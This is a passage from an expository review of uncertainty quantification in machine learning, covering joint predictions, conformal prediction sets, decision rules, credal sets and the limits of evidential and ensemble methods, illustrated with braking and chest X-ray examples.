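Tabular foundation models predict one outcome at a time. To get a joint distribution, users chain the predictions: they predict one quantity, add it to the inputs, and predict the next. Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?*, checked whether the order matters. For any real joint distribution it cannot, because

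p(a | b) p(b) = p(b | a) p(a)

Every model they tested broke this rule on every dataset. In one case, TabPFN's direct prediction of a wine's quality differed clearly from the average of its predictions for red and white wine, weighted by the probabilities it gave each colour. They conclude that nobody should trust such joint distributions for decisions that depend on how the variables are related.

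Other methods model the dependence between outcomes directly. Shen, Guo and Bach (2026), in *Generalized Engression Models*, train a network to generate vectors of outcomes, which can mix continuous and categorical values. On data about 242 species and on a health outcome with 17 components, the network matched specialised models on each component and modelled the joint distribution better.

A less demanding option is to reuse past errors. *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (2026) compares two forecasts for a set of economic decision tasks. One adds complete vectors of past errors to the predicted means, which preserves the links between tasks. The other draws each task's error separately. Both give the same distribution for each task, so testing one task at a time cannot distinguish them. In the full sample, preserving the links lowered the energy score, a version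 of the CRPS for vectors, by only 2%, but lowered the variogram score, which compares differences between pairs of outcomes, by 31%. A team that needs to capture these links should therefore choose a score that is sensitive to them.

### When the input itself is suspect

All of these distributions take the input as given. When a network trained on dry roads receives a photograph of snow, nothing in its output marks the photograph as unusual. Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando, in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, propose to close this gap with the joint distribution of input x and outcome y, given the training data D:

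p(x, y | D) = p(x | D) · p(y | x, D)

The factor p(y | x, D) is the usual predictive distribution. The factor p(x | D) describes which inputs to expect, so the model should not be trusted on an input for which this factor is very low. Aldoma and colleagues call this domain uncertainty, place it beside aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and argue that the product of the two factors contains all three.

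The proposal identifies a real omission, and it fits EASA's request that applicants specify how a system detects inputs unlike its training data. But it is hard to put into practice. *TabMGP* (2025), which uses TabPFN to simulate future data, describes modelling the inputs as challenging even in moderate dimensions, and instead resamples the observed ones. Resampling works for simulation, but it gives every new photograph a probability of zero.

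Low density is also an unreliable sign of an unusual input when inputs have many dimensions. Almost every draw from a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions lies between 29 and 34 units from the centre, yet the density is highest at the centre. If photographs followed such a distribution, their average would have the highest density, even though it would be a grey blur unlike any real photograph. A check for unusual inputs therefore needs to measure how typical an input is, as well as its density.

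The predictive distribution p(y | x, D) includes epistemic uncertainty but does not separate it from noise. If one network predicts a distance of 18 metres and another predicts 22, p(y | x, D) is the average of their densities. A single network that gave both distances equal probability, with the same spread around each, would produce the same curve. Predicting several outcomes jointly can remedy this because, as in the coin example, joint predictions distinguish a fixed unknown from randomness that is new in each outcome.

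### Objections and replies

Critics point out that a density is least reliable in the tails, where it matters most for safety decisions. If the training data include 100 stops in conditions like today's, and the true rate of skidding on ice in such stops is 4%, the observed share has a standard error of two percentage points. To establish with 95% confidence that the rate of an event is no higher than one in a million, a team would need about three million stops without an incident.

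Such failures barely change average scores. If the true margins follow C and a model reports only the main peak, its expected CRPS is 1.52 metres, against 1.48 for a perfect forecast. The difference is only 3%, even though the model gives crashes almost no probability. Landsgesell and colleagues likewise warn that similar scores do not imply similar tails, and that testing forecasts of rare events can take very large samples.

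Reporting a single number does not solve this problem. If no icy stop appears in the data, the estimated variance is about 1 instead of 25, and the estimated collision probability is close to zero. A measure that ignores the tails, such as the volume of the 90% region, is easier to estimate because it leaves out the rare outcomes that matter for collision risk. The objection does justify stating a limit, for example that the supplier has tested the distribution down to probabilities of 1% and that anything below that is extrapolated.

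A wrong parametric form is a more serious problem because more data does not fix it. A Gaussian network trained on unlimited data from C converges to A. Every member of a deep ensemble of such networks would do the same, so their agreement would suggest that no model uncertainty remained. Yet the chance of overrunning by 14 metres or more is one in 50 under C and one in 1.3 million under A.

Flexible methods reduce this risk, although the log-normal example shows that they can do worse than a well-chosen simple form when data are scarce. *Safe Probability* (2016) gives a more general reply, which is that a distribution can be a sound basis for some predictions and a terrible one for others, and does no harm if people use it only for the former. For example, A is a safe forecast of C for squared-error decisions but unsafe for judging crashes. Accepting this means giving up part of the original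 claim, because a distribution serves every user only if it is accurate everywhere. Otherwise, the supplier has to list the uses for which it has been checked.

The last objection is that a richer summary may contain no additional information. Yu and colleagues give a precise version. In their method, one model learns from many cheap simulations, and a second model corrects it using a few expensive ones. The second model receives the input x together with a summary of the first model's prediction. Let r be the error to be corrected, and let R be the smallest achievable mean squared error in predicting it. Adding the variance and nine quantiles to a summary that had only the mean changes R by

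R(mean only) − R(full summary) = E[(E[r | full summary] − E[r | mean only])²]

The right-hand side is never negative, so in the ideal case more detail cannot make the result worse. But once the first model is fixed, its variance and quantiles are functions of x, which is already an input to the second model. The two conditional expectations are therefore equal, and the gain is zero.

Real models fall short of this ideal, and the summaries can improve or worsen their performance. In tests on 31 problems, removing the variance or the quantiles lowered the method's rating by about 250 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. A gap that size means the better version wins about 81% of comparisons. With these features supplied, the second model apparently did not have to derive them from a handful of expensive examples.

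The same reasoning applies to people. According to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), a decision-maker who knows the true joint distribution of inputs and outcomes gains nothing from also seeing a prediction set. Few users know that distribution. A brake controller or a clinician usually gets only the summary and cannot reconstruct the distribution from the raw input, so they lose any information the summary omits. For example, the two skewed margins have equal means, variances and entropies, but their 1% quantiles are −8.0 and 5.05 metres, so adding that one number to the summary would distinguish the dangerous margin from the safe one.

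## The case for prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Few suppliers have enough data to check every probability that a predicted density implies. A supplier who reports a prediction set promises only that the set contains the true value with a stated probability. Conformal prediction lets the supplier keep that promise with any model, even a bad one, as long as new cases come from the same distribution as past ones.

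### Split conformal prediction step by step

The simplest version needs a trained model and calibration data, which are n further examples with known outcomes that were not used in training. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes it in four steps. Suppose the supplier of a stopping-margin model has nine calibration stops and wants 80% coverage, so the permitted failure rate α is 20%.

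1. Train the model on other data.
2. Compute the absolute error of its prediction for each calibration stop. In order of size, the errors are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 2.0 and 3.1 metres.
3. Take the error in place (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here that is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth error is 2.0.
4. Add this error to the new prediction and subtract it. If the model predicts a margin of 10 metres, the interval is 8 to 12.

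The proof requires only that the data be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. If the ten errors are ranked from smallest to largest, the error on the new stop is then equally likely to have any rank. It is at most 2.0 metres if it ranks among the first eight, which happens with probability 8/10. Coverage doesn't depend on the quality of the model, though a poor model has larger errors and therefore wider intervals.

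For 90% coverage, the supplier would use the ninth error, 3.1 metres. For 95%, the supplier would need a tenth error in step 3, which does not exist, so the interval has to be infinite. A finite interval requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration examples: 19 for 95% coverage, 999 for 99.9%, and 999,999 for a failure rate of one in a million.

The stated coverage is also an average over possible calibration samples, but a supplier has only one sample. The standard deviation of the actual coverage is 12 percentage points with nine calibration examples and a stated coverage of 80%, and about one point with 999 examples and a stated coverage of 90%.

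### Adaptive intervals and sets with gaps

The interval in the example is four metres wide in both clear weather and fog. Dividing each error by a predicted standard deviation is one way to let the width vary. In *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) instead calibrate quantiles predicted by a model.

Suppose the model predicts 5% and 95% quantiles of 7 and 13 metres for a calibration stop. The score is the distance from the true margin to the nearer end of this interval, counted as positive outside the interval and negative inside it. A true margin of 14 metres therefore scores 1, and a true margin of 9 metres scores −2. The method picks one score by the same ranking rule as before and moves both ends of every new interval outwards by that amount. A chosen score of 0.6 would widen a predicted interval of 7 to 13 metres to 6.4 to 13.6 metres, while a negative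 score would shrink it.

On 11 datasets with a 90% target, a quantile network without calibration covered only 88.5% of outcomes. With calibration, coverage was 90.05% and the intervals were slightly shorter on average (1.40 against 1.49, in units of the average size of the outcome). Ordinary split conformal prediction with a neural network produced intervals with an average length of 2.16. Romano and colleagues also calibrate the two ends separately, which raised the average length from 1.40 to 1.58 but controls the failure rate at each end. This is useful when only one end matters, such as the lower end for a car that must not run out of road.

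An interval describes forecast B poorly because the forecast has two peaks, at 5.1 and 14.9 metres. *CD-split and HPD-split* (2020) explains that an interval must include the region of low density between the peaks. An exercise by Angelopoulos and colleagues uses two predictions and scores each outcome by its distance to the nearer one. With predictions at B's peaks and a calibrated threshold of 1.6 metres, the prediction set consists of two pieces, 3.5 to 6.7 metres and 13.3 to 16.5 metres. The pieces merge once the threshold reaches 4.9 metres.

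A more general option is to use the negative of the predicted density as the score, which makes the set a highest density region with guaranteed coverage. *Flexible Conformal Highest Predictive Conditional Density Sets* (2024) describes a version that requires only one fitted model and no numerical integration. *Probabilistic Conformal Prediction Using Conditional Random Samples* (2022) describes a method that doesn't need a density. It draws random samples from the model and keeps all outcomes within a calibrated distance of at least one sample.

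*Bayesian Conformal Prediction as a Decision Risk Problem* (2026) notes that such a set suddenly loses a whole piece when the density threshold rises above the top of a smaller peak. If that piece covers the icy peak of forecast C, the set no longer includes the only outcomes that matter for safety.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Coverage is an average over inputs. If one stop in ten is on snow, a method with 90% coverage could produce sets that contain the true margin for every stop on a dry road and for none on snow. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* reports that applied papers sometimes wrongly describe conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty.

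Guaranteeing coverage for each input is impossible without assumptions about the distribution. A continuous input almost never occurs twice, so no finite dataset can rule out unusual outcomes at a particular input. Suppliers can calibrate separately for groups defined in advance, such as dry, wet and snowy roads, but each group needs enough calibration data of its own. Coverage of 99.9% on snow would take at least 999 calibration stops on snow. A good density estimate also helps. *CD-split and HPD-split* proves that conformal sets that converge to the true highest density regions approach the right coverage for nearly all inputs.

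The guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change. Suppose the errors on dry roads are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 metre, so that a 90% interval extends 1.64 metres either side of the prediction. If the standard deviation rises to 3 metres in winter, the same intervals contain the true margin only 42% of the time. Engineers can give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new conditions if they know how the conditions differ. They can also widen the intervals after each miss, but this requires learning the true outcomes quickly and doesn't prevent the early misses.

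Ten thousand camera frames from twenty landings are not exchangeable with frames from a new landing, because errors within a landing tend to persist from one frame to the next. A team that treats the frames as independent examples will greatly overestimate how much evidence it has.

### Choosing the coverage level

The 90% and 95% coverage levels are conventions. The level and the type of prediction set both affect whether the set includes the icy peak of forecast C. The table assumes unlimited calibration data and a correct forecast.

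| Type of set | At 90% (metres) | At 95% (metres) | At 99% (metres) | Icy peak included above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central interval | 8.7 to 12.6 | −13.7 to 12.9 | −15.2 to 13.6 | 92% |
| Outcomes above a density threshold | 9.1 to 12.9 | 8.5 to 13.5, and a thin strip at −14 | 8.1 to 13.9, and −15.4 to −12.6 | 94.9% |
| Lower bound only | Above 9.5 | Above 8.7 | Above −14.7 | 96% |

The 95% central interval includes the collisions, but the 95% lower bound excludes them. The collisions have a probability of 4%, which is more than the 2.5% that the interval leaves out at each end but less than the 5% that the lower bound leaves out at the dangerous end.

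The coverage level should therefore be based on the failure rate the operator tolerates on the dangerous side. An operator who accepts one collision in a thousand stops needs a lower bound with 99.9% coverage, and should brake harder whenever that bound is below zero. With the minimum of 999 calibration stops, the bound would depend on the worst error among them, so the supplier should collect several times as many.

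Calibration at a suitable coverage level can reveal a danger that the model omits. Suppose 4% of all stops end in a skid that nothing in the camera image predicts, and the model reports only C's main peak, centred on 11 metres. With enough calibration stops, the errors reach 24.3 metres at the 97% level, so split conformal prediction returns an interval from −13.3 to 35.3. The interval is crude, and part of it is absurd, but it includes the skids. At 95%, the calibrated interval is 8.4 to 13.6, which leaves them out.

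### Users for whom a set is enough

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, identify a type of user who loses nothing by receiving a set instead of a distribution. This user has a known utility u(a, y) for taking action a when the outcome is y, and wants a floor under it. For each input x, the user chooses an action a(x) and a floor ν(x) such that

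P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α

and tries to make the average floor as high as possible. This is value-at-risk applied to utility.

A user who knows only the prediction set should apply the max-min rule, which picks the action whose worst utility within the set is highest. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for α below one half, this rule gives the best guarantee over all the distributions that are consistent with the set's coverage. Their main example is a choice of treatment after a chest X-ray, with these utilities:

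| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Further tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If the set contains "normal" and "COVID-19", the worst utilities are 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the rule is to order further tests. If the set contains only "normal", the rule is to take no action.

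The central theorem is that the best policy based on a well-chosen set achieves the same average floor as the best policy based on the full distribution. In one direction of the proof, the worst utility of the max-min action within a set with coverage 1 − α is a valid floor, because the truth lies in the set with that probability. In the other direction, the best policy that uses the full distribution has action a\*(x) and floor ν\*(x). The set of all outcomes y for which u(a\*(x), y) ≥ ν\*(x) has coverage 1 − α because the policy satisfies the constraint, and the max-min rule applied to this set gives a floor of at least ν\*(x). *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) gives the corresponding result for a single input.

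To build the best sets, Kiyani and colleagues find, for each input and each coverage t, the highest utility θ(x, t) that some action achieves with probability at least t. The set consists of the outcomes for which that action yields at least θ(x, t). They then choose how much coverage each input gets by maximising

θ(x, t) + βt

where β is a price for coverage, the same for all inputs, set so that the average coverage is 1 − α. Take a patient who has a 60% chance of being normal and a 40% chance of COVID-19. Taking no action offers a floor of 10 with coverage 0.6, and further tests offer a floor of 4 with coverage 1. If β is above 15, the patient gets the tests. If it is below 15, the set contains only "normal", and the patient goes home with a floor that fails 40% of the time. The average guarantee permits this as long as other patients make up the coverage, so failures can accumulate among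 the hardest cases.

Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), uses a model's estimated probabilities in these formulas and chooses β on calibration data, which restores the coverage guarantee even if the estimates are wrong. It tries each possible outcome, so a continuous outcome would need a grid. Both experiments used a few discrete labels. In the X-ray test, a policy that maximised expected utility under calibrated probabilities took no action for more than 60% of COVID-19 cases. RAC with α = 2% reduced this to under 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%. In a film recommendation test with α = 5%, RAC recommended 75% fewer films that the user rated 1 or 2, but average utility fell by 15%.

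The contrast in the X-ray example is partly due to the utilities. If the only possibilities are "normal" and "COVID-19", taking no action has the highest expected utility until the probability of COVID-19 reaches 43%. A hospital that considers this threshold too high could give missed infections a much lower utility and still maximise expected utility.

The theorem also confirms that the user has to choose α carefully. For forecast C with α = 5%, normal braking leaves at least 8.7 metres of clearance with 95% probability. If utility rises with clearance, the best set at that coverage is everything above 8.7 metres. This set excludes the icy peak, so the car brakes normally. The max-min rule would make the car brake hard if it were applied to the central 95% interval, but only because that interval uses half of its 5% allowance to exclude the largest clearances, which are harmless.

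### A guarantee for each action

An average failure rate over all decisions can hide a dangerously high rate for one action. Suppose a hospital operates on 5% of patients, and its floor fails for 60% of them and for 2% of everyone else. The overall failure rate is 4.9%, which is within an allowance of 5%. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, therefore require the floor to hold with probability 1 − α among the cases that receive each action. Their algorithm, AC-RAC, replaces the single weight on coverage with a separate weight for each action.

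In the same X-ray task with α = 5%, AC-RAC was the only method tested that met the target for every action, though its average floor was slightly lower. It chose quarantine for 2.72% of the images, while the other methods never chose it. The sets were large, averaging 3.37 of the four diagnoses for AC-RAC and 3.25 for RAC, because of how the methods build them. Further tests have a utility of at least 4 for every diagnosis, so with a floor of 4 the set contains all four. The set may justify the action, but it would tell a clinician little about which diagnoses are likely.

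Zhu and colleagues prove their guarantee only for a finite list of actions, so engineers would have to divide braking force into steps. Braking also changes the outcome, whereas in the X-ray task the patient's condition is the same whichever action the doctor takes. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) gives each action its own prediction set and compares their worst cases. A car would need separate margins for normal and hard braking, but each recorded stop shows the result of only one kind of braking.

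### Users who minimise expected loss

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* mainly objects that a set does not show which of its members are more probable. A user who minimises expected loss needs those probabilities, and there is no single best way to act on a set without them. In the X-ray task, two patients could both receive the set "normal or COVID-19" although one has a 6% chance of infection and the other a 90% chance. A user following the max-min rule would order tests for both. Given the probabilities, the user would send the first patient home and quarantine the second, which raises the expected utility from 4.2 to 9.4 for the first and from 7.6 to 9.2 for the second.

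Defenders of prediction sets can reply that some users have good reason to care about the worst cases, which the critics accept for some medical decisions. They can also reply that conformal methods can calibrate whole predictive distributions, which suit people who minimise expected loss. But with this second reply they concede the objection, because the user then receives more than a set.

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, keep the set and change the rule. They look for the action with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution that gives the set a probability of at least 1 − α. That distribution puts 1 − α on the worst outcome inside the set and, if something outside is worse still, puts α on the worst outcome there. The expected loss of an action is then

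worst loss inside + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

where the second term counts only if it is positive. The max-min rule keeps only the first term.

The difference is large when rare mistakes carry very large losses. Wang and Dobriban turned the X-ray utilities into losses, then multiplied those from severe mistakes by ten, so that taking no action for a patient with COVID-19 has a loss of 100. For the set "normal", the max-min rule still selects no action, because the loss inside the set is zero. Under the new rule, the loss is 100α for no action and 6 for further tests, so it selects tests whenever α exceeds 6%. In their experiment with these losses, RAC's average loss rose sharply at larger values of α. Their own method, which also designs the sets for this rule, remained stable and almost eliminated the worst mistakes. With the original losses, it made fewer of those mistakes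 than RAC but had a slightly higher average loss.

They also ran a toy driving test, in which the model had to recognise from a photograph whether a hazard was close ahead, to the left or to the right. RAC's average loss began to rise once α passed about 3%, while the new method's did not.

Wang and Dobriban derive the rule for sets that have the stated coverage for each input. Real conformal sets lack this property, so the evidence for using the rule in practice comes from these experiments. The rule also cannot recover the missing probabilities. The central 90% intervals of forecasts B and C both lie on the safe side of zero, so the rule treats a collision as 10% likely in both cases, although the true probability is about one in 12 million for B and 4% for C. Finally, the rule needs an upper limit on the loss from a crash, because otherwise the worst loss outside the set is infinite.

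### How people use sets

Engineers can program a brake controller to follow the max-min rule, but people use sets in other ways. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* describes people who form their own judgment and check whether the set contains it, and others who consider only the options in the set. Clinicians in one interview study said they would use sets to rule out conditions that make a treatment dangerous. Someone who dislikes uncertainty might treat everything in the set as equally likely and everything outside it as impossible, in which case a user of C's 90% interval would dismiss the ice.

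A human expert may also have information that the model lacks. The stated 95% coverage does not account for what a doctor has learned by speaking to the patient, so it no longer describes the case as the doctor sees it.

Sets can still be useful despite these problems. A larger set indicates that the model is less certain, even where the exact guarantee fails, and in one study people labelled images more accurately when they had to choose from within the set. But the measured benefits over simpler displays are small. An image-labelling study compared sets with a list of the model's top labels and their scores. The largest advantage for sets was four percentage points of accuracy, on unfamiliar images.

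## The case for representing uncertainty about the distribution itself

Neither a prediction set nor a predictive density separates a risk that engineers have measured from one that a model has guessed. Forecast C gives a 4% probability of a collision on ice. On one road, that figure might come from 10,000 recorded stops, of which 400 ended in a skid. On another, with a surface that is rare in the training data, it might be an average over two possibilities. The model gives a probability of two thirds that cars skid on such surfaces 1% of the time, and one third that they skid 10% of the time:

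⅔ × 1% + ⅓ × 10% = 4%

The predictive distribution is C on both roads, but twenty more stops without a skid would leave the measured rate at about 4% and lower the guessed one to 1.6%. Whether the rate is measured or guessed also matters for the convoy of ten cars. The chance of three or more collisions is 0.6% if each car has an independent risk of 4%, but 2.3% if all ten share a single rate of either 1% or 10%.

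### Averaging and the worst case

Suppose a collision has a loss of 100 and handing over to the driver has a loss of 5. The car can also test its grip by braking lightly, which has a loss of 1 and reveals the true skid rate. After the test, the car carries on if the rate is below 5% and otherwise hands over.

A second-order distribution gives each possible rate a weight, and a decision-maker averages over the rates as well as the outcomes. A credal set contains every distribution that the decision-maker regards as possible, without weights, which here means all those with a skid rate from 1% to 10%. An event's lower and upper probabilities are the smallest and largest probabilities that any member of the set gives it. A cautious decision-maker finds each action's highest expected loss across the set, then picks the action for which that loss is lowest. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic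 Uncertainty* traces this minimax approach to John von Neumann and Abraham Wald, and presents it as an alternative to averaging.

| Action | Known rate of 4% | 1% or 10%, averaged | 1% to 10%, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Test the grip, then decide | 5 | 3.3 | 6 |
| Hand over | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The car should carry on in the first case, test its grip in the second and hand over in the third.

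Without the option of a test, the user would take the same action in the first two columns. When a user must make a single decision now and judges it by expected loss, a second-order distribution is no more useful than its average. It becomes useful when the user can learn more before deciding, or when one unknown affects many outcomes.

The worst-case rule is less extreme with a credal set than with a prediction set. If a prediction set includes a collision, the worst loss from carrying on is 100, however unlikely the collision is. With the credal set, the worst expected loss is 10. The rule still depends only on the upper end of the range, so it would select the same action even if nearly all the evidence supported a rate of 1%. Another rule minimizes the largest possible regret, which is the expected loss beyond that of the best action for the true rate. Regret can reach 5 for carrying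 on and 4 for handing over, but it is always 1 for the test, so this rule selects the test.

### Why some researchers prefer a set

The weights of two thirds and one third need a justification. An engineer who knows only that the rate lies between 1% and 10% might spread the probability evenly over that range, which gives an average of 5.5%. Spreading it evenly over the logarithm of the rate seems just as neutral but gives 3.9%. If the car can only carry on or hand over, it hands over at 5.5% and carries on at 3.9%, although the engineer has the same evidence in both cases.

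*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) argues that sets express ignorance more directly than a single distribution, which always makes assumptions in addition to specifying which hypotheses are plausible. Bülte and colleagues go further and describe a consensus that classical probability cannot represent epistemic uncertainty, which they give as the reason researchers turn to second-order distributions or credal sets. This overstates the agreement, since Bayesian statisticians have long used ordinary probabilities to represent epistemic uncertainty.

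Second-order distributions avoid one common ambiguity. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) points out that a 50% probability for each side of a coin may mean either that the coin is fair or that nothing is known about it. A uniform distribution over all possible biases can only mean that nothing is known, because the coin has just one true bias.

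Sets without weights also narrow slowly as data arrive. Twenty safe stops are about seven times as likely at a rate of 1% as at 10%, but they are possible at both, so the credal set still runs from 1% to 10%. To narrow it, the engineer needs a rule for discarding members that fit the data badly, and choosing the cutoff for that rule takes as much judgement as choosing the weights did.

### A credal method for regression

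Credal sets are simple for yes-or-no events, where they are intervals. They are harder to build for regression because, as *CLEAR* (2025) notes, the space of distributions has infinitely many dimensions. One way around this is a probability box, or p-box, which contains all distributions whose cumulative curve lies between a lower and an upper curve. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes each distribution in the box as capturing aleatoric uncertainty and the whole set as representing the lack of knowledge. For the uncertain road, the lower and upper curves are at 1% and 10% where the stopping margin is zero.

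*CREDO* (Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with conformal prediction. It first trains a Bayesian model, which produces many plausible settings of its parameters. For a 90% interval, each setting gives a 5% quantile and a 95% quantile for the new input. The method discards a small share of the 5% quantiles from the bottom and a small share of the 95% quantiles from the top. The lowest remaining 5% quantile and the highest remaining 95% quantile form an envelope. The method then widens or narrows this envelope by the same calibrated distance at each end, as conformalized quantile regression does.

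The envelope can reveal a danger that averaging hides. The central 90% interval of C runs from 8.7 to 12.6 metres, which excludes the outcomes on ice. If a third of the parameter settings put the chance of ice at 10%, the 5% quantile under those settings is −14 metres. The envelope then runs from −14 to 12.6 metres, as long as the method discards fewer than a third of the intervals' lower ends.

Cabezas and colleagues also split the width of the final interval into three parts. Suppose the individual intervals average 6 metres wide, the envelope is 8.3 metres wide and calibration adds 0.4 metres at each end. The total of 9.1 metres then consists of 6 metres of noise, 2.3 metres of epistemic uncertainty and 0.8 metres of calibration. An adaptive version discards fewer extreme settings where the nearest training examples are far away, so the envelope is wider there.

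Cabezas and colleagues tested both versions on 12 standard datasets with a target coverage of 90%, and averaged the results over 30 random splits. Every method came close to 90% overall, so the more useful comparison is on outliers, which they defined as the 5% of test inputs in the sparsest regions. They report that their two versions had the coverage closest to 90% on 9 of the 12 datasets. On a dataset about schooling, the basic version covered 88% of the outliers and conformalized quantile regression covered 79%. On data about the strength of concrete, conformalized quantile regression made intervals for outliers 0.83 times as long as those for typical inputs, while the adaptive version made them 1.15 times as long. On wave-energy data, however, every method covered only 84% to 86% of the outliers. On power-plant data, conformalized quantile regression had the better interval score, which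 penalises both width and misses (15.3 against 17.7 for the adaptive version, where lower is better).

Part of CREDO's advantage may come from its underlying model, a Bayesian neural network. All its competitors used boosted decision trees, whose predictions tend to flatten out beyond the training data. The outliers came from the same datasets as the other test cases, so the experiment does not cover a change in conditions, such as the first snow of winter. CREDO's credal set is a trimmed second-order distribution, so any fault in the Bayesian model that produced the distribution also affects the set.

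### What a loss function can teach

A network can learn a predictive distribution from examples because a proper scoring rule gives the true distribution the best expected score. Bengs and colleagues asked whether a loss can train a network to predict a second-order distribution in the same way. This is difficult because the training data contain outcomes but not the probabilities behind them. For example, the data can show whether a stop ended in a skid, but not whether the chance of a skid was 1% or 10%.

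The usual approach is to average an ordinary loss over the second-order distribution. Let θ be a skid rate drawn from a second-order distribution with mean m and variance v, and let y be 1 for a skid and 0 otherwise. With the Brier score, the average loss is

E[(θ − y)²] = (m − y)² + v

The variance v only increases the loss. For the uncertain road, v is 0.0018, so reporting the uncertainty honestly adds 0.0018 to the loss on every stop, compared with falsely reporting that the rate is exactly 4%. Training therefore drives v to zero, however few examples there are. Bengs and colleagues prove the same for every convex loss, including the logarithmic score.

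Developers counter this with a second penalty, which grows as the second-order distribution becomes more concentrated. The penalty's strength, λ, determines how much uncertainty the network reports. Bengs and colleagues prove that the distribution still collapses to a point if λ is too small, and that it never converges to the truth, even with unlimited data, if λ is too large. They also simulated a fair coin, and the table gives the entropy of the learned distribution over the coin's bias, on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to 9.97 (complete ignorance).

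| Strength λ | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 6.43 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 8.19 | 4.87 |

In the lower three rows, uncertainty falls as the data accumulate, as it should. But after the same 1,000 tosses, the reported uncertainty can be anything from zero to 8.19, depending on λ, which has nothing to do with the coin. Developers could make λ shrink as the dataset grows, but they would still be setting the uncertainty themselves. The theorems leave open whether some intermediate λ might work properly.

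These results concern classification. Deep evidential regression has a related fault, although Amini and colleagues introduced it as a way to learn a grounded representation of both kinds of uncertainty. Its fit to the data depends on the distribution of the outcome, a Student's t with 2α degrees of freedom, centre γ and squared width

β(1 + ν) / (να)

Different values of ν and β can give the same width. In the earlier example, with γ = 20, ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 10, the noise variance was 5 and the variance of the mean was 1.25. Changing ν to 0.25 and β to 2.5 swaps the two variances. The squared width is 4.17 in both cases, so observed outcomes cannot show which split is right. Only the penalty on evidence distinguishes them, and it is always lower for a smaller ν. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) shows that training can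 keep lowering the loss by moving ν towards zero, whatever the data.

An experiment by Meinert and colleagues helps explain why the method often gives sensible results. They repeated one of the original experiments with 50 networks, each trained on 1,000 noisy points from a cubic curve. Large errors early in training pushed ν down fastest. By the end of training, ν mostly reflected how quickly the network had learned each region, which happens to be a fair guide to where data were missing. But the network's estimate of the noise was far too low, peaking at about 0.7 when the true standard deviation was 3 everywhere. Meinert and colleagues conclude that the method is a heuristic whose epistemic values are meaningful only relative to one another.

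Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, extended the analysis to a wide range of evidential methods for classification, regression and counts. They compared the evidential distributions with a reference distribution, the spread of predictions from ordinary networks each trained on a fresh dataset of the same size. In their simulations, the two differed clearly at every penalty strength they tried. They describe the penalty as fixing an uncertainty budget for the whole training set.

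Defenders of evidential methods largely accept the proofs. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which models how people click on ranked results, acknowledges that its training does not converge to an appropriate distribution. It keeps the method as a useful proxy and adds an entropy penalty and early stopping to prevent collapse. Jürgens and colleagues note that a task such as spotting unfamiliar inputs needs only a ranking. This defence is reasonable for a system that flags the least familiar 1% of images for review, but not for a car that has to compare a 10% upper probability with a 5% threshold.

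### Errors that all the networks share

Ensembles avoid the problem of second-order losses because each network learns only an ordinary distribution. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, argue that they still miss much of what a model doesn't know. Their argument starts from a decomposition of the expected error. For squared error, with f the true mean, f̂ the prediction of one trained network and f̄ the average prediction over all possible training sets and random starts, it is

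E[(y − f̂)²] = σ² + (f − f̄)² + Var(f̂)

The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of the noise, the squared bias and the variance. More data or a better model could reduce the last two, so both are epistemic. The variance comes from which examples are in the training set and from the random choices made in training. Members of a deep ensemble share one training set, so their disagreement reflects only the random choices.

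Because a network learns its variance from its own errors, the ensemble reports bias as aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose the true distance averages 20 metres with a noise variance of 1, and every network predicts 17. Each learns a variance of 1 + 3² = 10. The networks agree, so the ensemble reports an aleatoric uncertainty of 10 and an epistemic uncertainty of zero, even though 9 of the 10 comes from bias and could be removed. The total is correct, so a system that hands over control whenever the expected squared error is too large would still behave properly, but a team that used the split to decide whether to collect more data would wrongly conclude that there was nothing to gain.

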